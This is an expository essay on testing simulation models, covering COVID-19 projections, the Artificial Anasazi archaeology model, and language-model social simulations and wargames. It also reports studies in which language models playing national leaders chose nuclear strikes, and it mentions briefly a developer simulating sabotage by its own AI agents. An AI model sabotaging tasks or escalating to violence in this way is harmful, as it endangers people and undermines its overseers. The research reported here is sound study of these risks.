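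Rice and colleagues chose the new settings after seeing the deaths, which makes the match a calibration. They acknowledge that changes to other settings could have fitted the data too. Their result shows that the model can reproduce the first wave, which some models couldn't, but it doesn't show that the projections of 16 March were accurate. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* nevertheless presented this work as a vindication.

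Some people who relied on the model made forecasts that proved wrong. Northcott (2022) collects several in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*. On 20 March, government advisers thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even with additional measures, but it did not. Later in March, with the lockdown in place, Ferguson told Parliament that UK deaths would not exceed about 20,000, which was a huge underestimate. The first forecast was too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, so a simple correction for pessimism would not have fixed both.

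### A projection whose conditions never held

The figure of 510,000 deaths is a conditional projection rather than a forecast. It estimates what would happen if the government took no measures and people did not change their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called "unlikely". The government did act, and in many places people cut their contacts before anyone required it, so a much lower death toll in the first wave neither refutes nor supports the projection. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that smoking and drinking will probably cause a fatal heart attack within ten years. If the patient reforms and survives, the doctor was not wrong, though nobody will ever know whether the warning was accurate.

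An AI developer that simulates sabotage by its agents and then tightens its controls faces the same difficulty. If there were little or no sabotage over the following year, that would be consistent with either a good simulation or one that exaggerated the risk.

Less obviously, publishing a projection can also change how individuals behave. If frightening projections make people more careful than the modellers assumed, social distancing will work better than it does in the model. The effectiveness of social distancing is one of the three inputs that matter most, so even the projection for the policy that the government *adopts* will be off. Van Basshuysen and colleagues admit that this influence on individuals is more speculative than the influence on policy. It is hard to separate from people's reactions to the news from Italy or to a neighbour in hospital.

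Northcott does not accept the point about conditions as an excuse, arguing that a model nobody can test is faulty because the modellers will never get the feedback they need to improve it. Northcott adds that CovidSim can be partly tested using its projections for policies close to those actually adopted, and that it did badly on these tests. Northcott concludes that its advice carried "no epistemic weight at all".

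### Whether it could still guide the choice

That verdict seems too harsh, because a government can choose between two policies without an accurate forecast of deaths. White and colleagues argue that when serious harm is imminent and delay would be harmful, governments may act on weaker evidence than usual. The evidence must still be good enough to show which option is better, and whether it is depends partly on how much the options' outcomes differ.

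Under the best mitigation policy, peak demand for intensive care was at least eight times capacity, so the estimate of demand could have been several times too high without changing the conclusion. Ferguson and colleagues disclosed that they had doubled this estimate in the preceding days, after seeing data from Italy and the UK. Without that revision, demand would still have been at least four times capacity. The revision applied to demand for beds, and the team had set deaths separately to match the overall fatality rate, so Northcott misreads the disclosure when he takes it to mean that projected deaths had doubled almost overnight. Correcting the error in R0 would also have strengthened the case for acting, since a faster epidemic would have filled the hospitals sooner.

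A more serious threat to the conclusion is that the projections left out voluntary changes in behaviour. If people under a mitigation policy had voluntarily stayed at home out of fear, the peak might have been far lower. Varying R0 or the fatality rate could not reveal this effect.

Finer rankings depended more on goals and assumptions. In the simulations, adding school closures to the best mitigation policy lowered the peak demand for intensive care but increased total deaths. Mitigation prevented about half of the deaths without the closures, and less than a third with them. Rice and colleagues reproduced this result and explained that closing schools left more people susceptible when the measures ended after three months, and a later wave then reached the elderly. The ranking depends on whether the government cares more about peak demand for intensive care or total deaths. It also assumes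 that no vaccine arrives in time to prevent many of the postponed infections.

The simulation could not establish that suppression was the "only viable strategy". CovidSim counts infections, hospital beds and deaths. Ferguson and colleagues said they had not considered the economic or ethical implications of either strategy, and that it was not at all certain that suppression would succeed in the long term.

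## Artificial Anasazi: an agent-based model tested against the archaeological record

Imperial's projections were hard to test partly because the government and the public could react to them. Models of the distant past don't have this problem. One of the best known is Artificial Anasazi, which simulates the farmers who lived in Long House Valley, in northeastern Arizona, until they all left around 1300. Anasazi is an older name for the Ancestral Puebloans, whose descendants include today's Pueblo peoples.

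Like CovidSim, Artificial Anasazi is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact, producing group patterns. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) reported that the model "closely reproduces the main features" of the valley's history and, more boldly, that it "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

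### Households on a reconstructed landscape

The valley covers only 96 square kilometres, and its past climate is unusually well known. The team used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced in every year from 400 to 1400. They placed simulated households on this landscape, starting in the year 800. Each household represents five people who each eat 160 kg of maize a year, for a total of 800 kg. The team took figures like these from studies of historic Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers.

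In simplified form, the rules for each household are:

1. It harvests its plot, eats, and stores any surplus, up to two years' supply.
2. It adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, judging by last year's. If the total is too little for the coming year, it looks for a new plot.
3. It takes the nearest free plot that should yield at least 800 kg. If there is none, it leaves the valley.
4. It makes its home near the plot, but in a less productive zone, and as close to water as possible.
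5. Once a daughter is old enough to marry, it may split in two, with a chance of about one in eight each year. It dies out when it reaches a maximum age.

An earlier version produced far too many households, and whenever the team changed the agents' settings to reduce the population, the population collapsed too soon. For the 2002 version, the team made the households and the land more varied. They then searched eight settings for the combination that brought the number of households closest to the archaeological estimates. Six settings governed the households' fertility and lifespan, and two governed the average size and variability of harvests.

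### What the model matched and missed

Until the late 1200s, the simulated number of households rises and falls much as the archaeological estimate does, though it is too low for the first 200 years and too high at the peak just after 1100. Simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between farming zones and shift northward over the centuries, as the real ones did.

The model's biggest failure is that a smaller population stays in the north of the valley at the end of the simulation, where the land could still feed it, when in fact everyone left. Axtell and colleagues infer that food shortage alone did not drive everyone out, and suggest that social pressures, disease or a community too small to maintain its institutions may have contributed. This is a sensible way to use a model's failure. They also think the number who could have stayed gives a clue to how strong the social causes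 were, which is harder to defend because the difference between the simulated and actual populations reflects everything the model omits, as well as any error in the maize estimates.

Later accounts can overlook the failure. For example, *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) says that the simulation reproduces the valley's abandonment and places the model on the highest attainable level of its scale for judging explanations.

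The match with the population curve is a calibration, because the team chose the eight settings to fit the whole period from 800 to 1350. That left no years to test them on. The team could have fitted the settings to the years before 1100, then compared the rest of the run with the record without changing anything. Researchers can apply the same principle to simulations whose agents are language models. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) requires them to fix the baseline world before running any of the rules they want to test, so that calibration cannot favour a rule.

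The settlement maps are a better test than the population curve because the search did not use them. However, the clusters along zone boundaries follow almost directly from the fourth rule, which requires a household to live close to its plot but in a less productive zone. The northward shift is stronger evidence, since no rule requires households to move north.

The historical curve is itself an estimate, based on the number of house sites at each date and an assumed five people per house (Diamond 2002, *Life with the artificial Anasazi*). Axtell and colleagues counted five surface rooms, or one pithouse, as one household. If families typically used four rooms, there would have been 25% more households at sites with surface rooms. Calibrating the model to a larger average harvest could have hidden this error.

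### A rival without any behaviour

A complicated model should do better than a simple one on the same data before anyone concludes that the added complexity helps. The National Weather Service's forecasts for Norman did better than a simple model, but CovidSim's headline figure for deaths was close to the result of a simple multiplication.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a rival of this kind. The rival sets the number of households each year equal to the valley's carrying capacity, which is the number of plots that could feed one household that year. It does not simulate families, marriages or moves. Janssen found that the original model's success depended on two settings that adjust the carrying capacity, the average harvest and its variability, and that the agents' behaviour added "only a modest improvement". The model with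 agents fitted best with an average harvest of 56% of the original estimate and a variability of 0.4. On one of two error measures, the same values also gave the best fit for the carrying capacity alone.

A rough calculation with the yields that Janssen lists shows why these settings matter. In a year of normal rainfall, a hectare in the north or middle of the valley yields 821 kg before any adjustment for soil quality, and a household needs 800 kg. If soil quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, as in the earlier version, about 60% of these plots can feed a household, which explains the excess population. Cutting all harvests to 60% of their original size would leave almost no plots that can. With a standard deviation of 40%, the same cut leaves about 6%. Making soil quality more varied therefore allowed the team to reduce the population without wiping it out.

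Even the modest improvement is weak evidence for the household rules, because Janssen fitted five settings in the agent-based model and only two in the rival model. Extra settings usually improve the fit to the data used to choose them, whether or not they represent anything real.

### Rebuilding and describing a model

Rebuilding a model independently can expose errors and unstated choices that rerunning the original code would miss. It also shows whether the published description is complete. In the paper, households use up their maize month by month, but the code works in whole years. The paper is also inconsistent. The minimum age at which a daughter can start a new household is 15 in one table and 16 in another, and the maximum distance from home to farm is 1 km in one place and 1,600 metres in another. Janssen followed the code where it conflicted with the paper. That was reasonable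 for reproducing the results, but it made the rebuild less independent, because any mistake in the parts he followed would carry over.

The ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues published in 2006, is meant to prevent such confusion. Modellers describe every model under the same headings, including its purpose, its agents and their attributes, the order of events in each time step, the starting conditions and the input data. An author who has to state the time step under a fixed heading is more likely to notice if the code uses a different time step.

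A user of the new version's published code reports on the forum page for *Artificial Anasazi 1.1.0* that it reproduces Janssen's results, but that the map wraps round at its edges by default. This is a problem because a household at one edge of the valley can treat land at the opposite edge as close by. Matching the paper's results could not have revealed this, because the rerun used the same default.

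Model alignment goes further than replication by checking whether two models of the same system give identical numbers, similar distributions of results, or at least the same relationships between causes and effects. *A Family of Five is Not the Same as One Household* (Warren, Sattenspiel and colleagues, 2016) replaces the households in Artificial Anasazi with individual people, partly to study how disease affects a population. As its title suggests, the two representations are not interchangeable. If two such models are otherwise identical, researchers can attribute a difference in their results to that one change.

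### Different rules, the same curve

Modellers call it equifinality when different rules or settings lead to the same result. The two explanations for the safeguards' shared failures were an example.

Equifinality appears first in the settings of Artificial Anasazi. Stonedahl and Wilensky calibrated the model with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They calibrated eleven settings, including some that Axtell and colleagues had held fixed. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) used the result as their starting point in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*. In this calibration, each person needs about 185 kg of maize instead of 160, and the average harvest is 64% of the original estimate. A household of five therefore needs a plot with an unadjusted yield of 925 ÷ 0.64, or about 1,445 kg. In Janssen's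 calibration the figure is 800 ÷ 0.56, or about 1,429 kg. The two calibrations differ in how much people ate and harvested, but the plot yield a household needs is the same to within about 1%. The population curve therefore constrains the ratio of need to harvest much more tightly than it constrains either quantity alone.

Gunaratne and Garibay then varied the rule for choosing land. They used a computer search to build new rules from components such as soil quality, last year's yield, the presence of neighbours and moving to a different zone. In 15 of 20 runs, the best rule fitted the household counts better than any earlier calibration of the nearest-plot rule, whose best error score was 733.6 (lower is better). Quite different rules beat that score. Choosing the best soil scored 706, choosing the plot with the highest yield last year scored 714, and moving to another zone scored 715.

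They concluded that the real households probably looked for good soil and company and knew the whole valley well, which they say agrees with other archaeological findings. They also ran the original rule and three new ones based on soil quality 100 times each, with slightly varied settings, and all three new rules fitted better. This is good evidence that the nearest-plot rule isn't needed to produce the curve, but much weaker evidence about what the households actually did. The rule of moving to another zone came out best in four of the twenty searches, with scores from 715 to 753, so chance and small differences in settings can change one rule's score by 38 points. That is almost as much as the 45 points between the best and worst of the 15 successful rules. The paper also describes its distance factor inconsistently, as favouring nearby plots in one passage and distant plots in another.

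More careful statistics may not solve the problem when data are scarce. *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2021), a summary from the research programme PCHES, describes a test in which researchers generated data from a known model of people abandoning their houses, then tried to recover the model from the data. Limited data might not be enough to identify the correct structure, even though the researchers knew it was among the candidates.

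A different kind of data may help more. Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005, requires a model to match several patterns at once, preferably at different scales. Fewer wrong models can match all the patterns than can match any one of them. For Long House Valley, the patterns might include the population curve, the sizes and locations of settlements, the northward shift and the final abandonment. A model in which households look for the best soil and one in which they simply change zones might produce the same total population but different settlement locations. Gunaratne and Garibay acknowledge that they did not test their rules against the spatial patterns, so this comparison could still rule out some of those rules.

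### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Joshua Epstein, who helped create the model, is the best-known advocate of what he calls generative explanation. His motto, quoted by Grüne-Yanoff (2009) in *The explanatory potential of artificial societies*, is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". To grow a pattern is to specify agents whose interactions produce it. The motto makes this necessary for explaining the pattern, but Epstein says explicitly, in a passage quoted in *ABM fundamentalism* (2016), that it is not sufficient. A set of rules that produces the pattern is only a candidate explanation. The 2002 paper, which Epstein co-wrote, says less cautiously that to "explain" a history *is* to specify agents that generate it, and the model goes a long way toward an explanation by that criterion.

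Grüne-Yanoff objects that a simulation gives a causal explanation only if there is independent evidence for its rules. A simulated car crash can explain a shattered windscreen because it relies on well-confirmed laws of motion and measurements of the actual car. Nobody can observe how the Ancestral Puebloans chose their fields, and behaviour varies so widely among small farming societies that evidence from one may not apply to another. Artificial Anasazi also assumes that households followed the same rules throughout the settlement of an empty valley, rapid growth, slow decline and the final crisis.

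Grüne-Yanoff gets one of his supporting examples wrong. He says Axtell and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced households with individuals of varying ages, but they had only proposed this as future work. His broader claim, that many other rules would produce the curve about equally well, had little direct support in 2009. Gunaratne and Garibay have since provided that support, although they were trying to find the right rule.

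The objection succeeds against the 2002 criterion. If rules for choosing the best soil, the highest yield or a different zone can each generate the curve, generating it cannot show which rule the households followed. Epstein's weaker claim, that growing a pattern is necessary to explain it, is also doubtful here, because Janssen's carrying capacity accounts for most of the curve without any agents. Epstein could reply that carrying capacity doesn't show how families came to fill the valley. That is true, but if many different rules would have filled it, the choice among them adds little to an explanation of the total population. Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, likewise argue that one can accept generative explanation without holding that social explanations must start from individuals.

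Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) reverses this procedure. The researcher starts from the target pattern and evolves agents that produce it, much as Gunaratne and Garibay did. This makes rival explanations easier to find, but choosing between them still requires evidence that the search did not use.

For Long House Valley, the evidence supports the claim that simulated households following simple rules, on this reconstructed landscape and with tuned harvests, can produce a population curve close to the archaeological one until shortly before the abandonment. It also gives some support to the claim that the supply of good farmland limited the population for much of the period. This second claim rests mainly on the reconstructed climate and Janssen's comparison, and would still hold even if every rule about how households chose their land were wrong.

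## Language models standing in for people

In Artificial Anasazi, the modellers wrote every rule that the households followed. In many newer simulations, a language model makes the decisions instead. The researcher gives it a short description of a person, known as a persona, and asks what that person would say or do next. These agents can argue and remember conversations, which the households in Artificial Anasazi could not. But the text of the persona becomes part of the simulation, and nobody can tell by reading it which details affect the results.

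*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the layout of a persona description can matter. The test used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the team ran 30 games under each condition. The persona always described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but it was laid out as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

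When two agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.2 played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The gap between the two layouts was about 77 points for Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for Google's gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2.

The gap was even wider when gpt-5.2 played against a program that always cooperates. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, since cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. The agents with the table must have defected, and those with the paragraph cooperated, in practically every round.

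A researcher who tried only one layout could therefore have reported that gpt-5.2 cooperates or that it exploits others, depending on the layout, and extra runs with the same layout would not have revealed the problem. Published findings conflict in a similar way. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) contrast a study in which language models kept cooperating with opponents who defected up to 30% of the time with another in which they never cooperated again after a betrayal. Different prompts may explain the conflict, though the studies also differed in other ways.

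If the program could not read an agent's reply after one retry, it counted the reply as a defection. A layout that produced more unreadable replies would therefore have seemed to produce less cooperation. Ye and colleagues logged these failures, so anyone with the data can check whether they affected the results.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same choices as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" made agents more cooperative, while changing how the program displayed the game's history made little difference.

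### The echo-chamber experiment and the TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and an opinion about regulating advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, the agents saw recent posts from their direct neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Their opinions never changed, so the experiment could show who interacted with whom but not whether anyone became more extreme.

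In the starting network with the fewest links between like-minded agents, 46% of reposts and replies went to agents on the same side. In two networks with somewhat more such links, the share was 54%. Doubling the number of posts that agents saw, from five to ten, raised the share from 54% to 57%. Neither the length of the agents' memory nor how often they were active had a significant effect.

The team then varied who held the best-connected positions. The figure was 76% when supporters of regulation held them and 69% when opponents did. These networks had about the same share of like-minded links as an earlier network that gave 54%. Some other feature of the networks must therefore have changed the figure by about 15 points or more, which is a larger effect than the share of like-minded links had.

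A result that depends on how often like-minded people are linked may still be true of some societies, because how often such people are connected is a fact about a society. The same reasoning does not apply to a result that depends on the layout of a persona, since nothing in a society corresponds to that layout.

Ye and colleagues propose an audit called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It lists eight design choices, such as the language model, the agents' memory and the network, and five presentation choices, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. Researchers state their claim and decide which of these choices are part of the phenomenon and which are incidental. Before looking at any results, they also set the criteria for the claim to survive. They then run the variations and label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation,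 or inconclusive.

No study can vary everything, so the audit should be as demanding as the claim:

- An exploratory claim offers a possibility worth studying. It needs evidence that the result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model.
- A mechanism claim needs more. Researchers should vary the agents, their memory, the way they interact, their environment and the measurements.
- A policy claim says what an intervention would do, such as a new moderation rule. It needs the strongest audit, because readers may take it as a prediction about the real world.

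Higher-stakes and more open-ended simulations also need more testing. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several models before making any claim about language-model agents in general. If they had tested only deepseek-v3.2, they would have concluded that layout hardly matters.

Passing the audit would not show that the agents resemble people. Deepseek-v3.2 behaved almost identically under different layouts, but it may be consistently unlike a human player. Ye and colleagues accept that conclusions about human behaviour need a separate comparison with human data.

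### How published simulations were validated

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Only about a third of the studies used comparison with human data as a main method of validation. Subjective checks were the main form of validation in 22 studies and the only form in 15. In these checks, a person or, in some studies, a language model judges whether the agents seem believable or whether the outcome resembles a familiar social pattern. One person classified all the studies, so another reader might count a few differently.

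Most of the studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. In an example from Larooij and Törnberg, one run with 100 agents takes 100,000 calls to the language model, which would have cost $100 with GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $100,000. (They give half a million dollars, apparently an arithmetic error.) But cost is a poor reason to run a simulation only once, since ten repeats of a single set-up would have cost only $1,000, or $50 with the cheapest model.

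Larooij and Törnberg argue that agents that talk realistically need no less calibration than agents that follow simple rules. Almost all the studies they reviewed used a general-purpose language model without fitting it to data about the people it was meant to represent. The calibration these studies reported was mostly rewriting the prompt until the output looked right, which improves little besides face validity. Realistic language may also be irrelevant to the research question. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm changes what people share, the researchers need to compare the agents' sharing with real sharing, because a post can sound human even if no person would have shared it.

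In statistical comparisons, language models write longer, more polite and more articulate messages than people do, though raters often cannot tell generated text from human text.

Matching a well-known social pattern is also weak evidence, because the model's training data probably included descriptions of the pattern. The simulated farmers of Long House Valley had no information about the real valley emptying around 1300, but a language model placed in a famous psychology experiment may have been trained on accounts of the result.

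*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, sets out six requirements for simulations that use language models in place of people: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Agents should differ from one another, interact, and remember what happened. Their instructions should not push them towards the expected result, and they should not be able to work out which experiment they are in. Researchers should also compare the outcome with data from real people, not only with a theory. When Zhou and colleagues reran published simulations under stricter conditions of this kind, the reported effects often failed to appear.

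### The average persona

The requirement that agents differ is hard to meet. Language models tend to give the typical answer whichever person they are playing. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona" and attribute it to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions but does little to reward reproducing rare ones.

One example is a game in which each player guesses a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses clustered at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but people also chose many of the numbers in between, which GPT-4 seldom did.

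Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data or published findings. All 14 checked whether the average matched, but only nine checked the spread, and most of the nine found less variety among the agents than among people.

If simulated people vary less than real ones, a simulation can get the outcome for a whole group wrong even when the average is right. In a model of crowds by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If everyone instead needed 50 others, which is roughly the average, nobody would start, so a simulation of average people would fail to predict the riot.

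Some group outcomes do not depend on variety among the agents. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when all the agents have the same preferences, and Wu and colleagues cite a version with language models that did the same. They suggest that when simulated agents vary too little but their average behaviour is about right, researchers should claim only broad group patterns, not exact proportions or individual histories. This seems a sensible default, but the riot example shows that even a broad pattern can be wrong if it depends on a few unusual people.

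### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that language models can represent particular people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

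Comparing each agent with a specific person is a much better test than asking whether the agent seems believable. The comparison also allowed for people's inconsistency. Agents based on interviews had smaller differences in accuracy between racial and political groups than agents given only demographic descriptions.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) later reported less encouraging results. Across 19 studies, it compared people's answers with those of agents built from detailed data about them. The agents were about 75% accurate, but personas based only on demographics did as well. The correlation between the agents' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, although the detailed data did improve it. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because an agent that always gives the typical answer will often be right, even though its answers don't reflect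 how people differ.

Even if the agents predicted individuals almost perfectly, that would not validate a simulation of what those individuals do together. If one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99, then all 100 end up rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter needed two instead, the first person would start and nobody would follow. A simulation that represented the other 99 people exactly but missed this difference would predict 100 rioters when there was only one.

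Park and colleagues' agents answered questions separately, which is why Larooij and Törnberg left the study out of their review. In a simulated committee, each agent would instead respond to messages from other agents, which are wordier and more polite than people's, and one agent's small errors would become inputs to the next. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that believable individuals do not guarantee accurate group outcomes. Researchers need records of real committees to validate a simulated one.

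### A US–China crisis played by experts and by models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for military decisions in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

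The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had been trained. Whatever a team recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the teams chose how to respond to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to invasion.

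GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each writing the discussion for a whole team of six and then choosing the team's actions. Each model played 80 games in the final comparison.

The models and the experts both responded to China's posture. None of GPT-4, GPT-4o or the experts responded significantly to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 actions, and found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

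These counts are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to roughly 18 percentage points would not be statistically significant for an action that about half the teams choose. The counts also weight all actions equally. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. Telling it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it fire more often.

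The results also changed as the study grew. The conference version by Lamparth and colleagues covers 107 experts in 21 teams and only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In that version, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. The weapon's accuracy affected both models' choices, whereas in the larger version it affected neither model's choices, and the crew's training affected those of GPT-3.5. China's posture was the only factor that influenced the experts and both models in both versions. The two samples overlap, so the larger version is not an independent replication.

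All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, and more likely to increase arms production after the misfire. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more often to choose targets while leaving the decision to fire to a human.

The discussions differed even more. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Writing a discussion before choosing still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose more aggressively, which brought them closer to the experts, but it also made them choose more actions in total, which took them further away. The team set the discussion length after seeing these effects, so some of the agreement in the final comparison may come from calibration.

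The simulated advisers' backgrounds made no significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in any model's choices even when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. But in Ye and colleagues' experiment, changing only the layout of a persona could reverse an agent's behaviour. The experiments used different models and tasks, but together they show that researchers can't assume a persona's effect depends on its meaning.

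The measure of aggression is also rough. The conference version lists 14 options for the second move and classifies 12 as aggressive, including defending, deterring and gathering intelligence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in one game, these three models resembled expert players in some respects but not in others. The models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected newer ones to produce better discussions. The experts were also stand-ins and, unlike a real National Security Council, they knew that no one would die if they chose badly. Even if a model matched their choices perfectly, that would not show how closely players in a game resemble officials in a crisis.

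### ChatGPT as Russia

A wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute had no comparison of this kind. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. The five turns covered about a day in total according to the main text, but about a day each according to the appendix, so a reader can't judge whether Russia escalated at a realistic pace.

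The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed whether the AI had behaved plausibly, which is a test of face validity. No human team played Russia for comparison, and there was only one game.

The reviewers recognised much of ChatGPT's behaviour. It combined naval pressure, energy export cuts, invented legal claims and deniable undersea operations, while staying below the threshold of open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations and released staged footage of the incident. This divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

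But the specialists also found this Russia too logical and measured. It made no nuclear threats, took no disproportionate risks, and never used the personal contacts between leaders that the specialists expected from the Kremlin. The prompt may explain much of this restraint, because it told the AI to weigh a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe also points to the language model's tendency to produce reasonable, consensus answers. Taillandier and colleagues suggest that safety training, which can stop language models from portraying realistic conflict, may also be a cause. Rerunning the scenario without the penalty would help separate the prompt's effect from the other two.

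Expert review was most useful for finding mistakes. The AI based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Anyone can check errors like these against a treaty or trade records. An expert's impression that a move was typical of Russia is harder to check, and the specialists' picture of Russia could be wrong.

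Wolfe recommends giving future versions a profile of the leader, a sensitivity to humiliation and sharper swings in risk-taking. These changes might well make the opponent more realistic, but they come from the specialists' criticisms. If the same specialists approved of the next version, that would mostly show that the developers had followed their advice. A better test would use past crises that the prompt's writers had not used and that could not have appeared in the language model's training data, though few such crises are likely to have usable records.

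How much this matters depends on the purpose. If it is to make allies argue about a difficult choice, the opponent only has to be credible enough to start the argument, and ChatGPT was. But the attachés' approval would be very weak evidence if NATO wanted to know whether Russia would back down when Norway boarded the platform. Wolfe acknowledges that validating the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

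## Language models playing leaders in nuclear crises

In one wargame, ChatGPT played Russia and made no nuclear threats. In others, language models playing national leaders have launched nuclear weapons, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. In the best-known result, from February 2026, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how the game worked and what its designer counted as use.

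### Eight nations and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work. Each of its simulations had eight fictional countries, all played by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences for all eight countries before the next day. The team tested five models and ran ten simulations with each from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. The prompt told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

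From the neutral start, about 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. Nuclear strikes made up 7% of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The justification it generated for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

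Even the neutral start included a country, Orange, whose description said it wanted its historic territory back "by all available means, including military interventions". Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions significantly affect what the models do.

The scoring method also affects which models look most escalatory. A nuclear strike counts for 60 points, military posturing for 4 and a de-escalating action for −2, and a country's daily score is the sum of the points for its actions that day. In the neutral starting scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions, most of them mild. The paper accordingly calls GPT-4 one of the two most escalation-averse models, while the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from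 LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), puts it among the two most escalatory.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they lowered its temperature (how randomly it picks words) from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48%. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before each move cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

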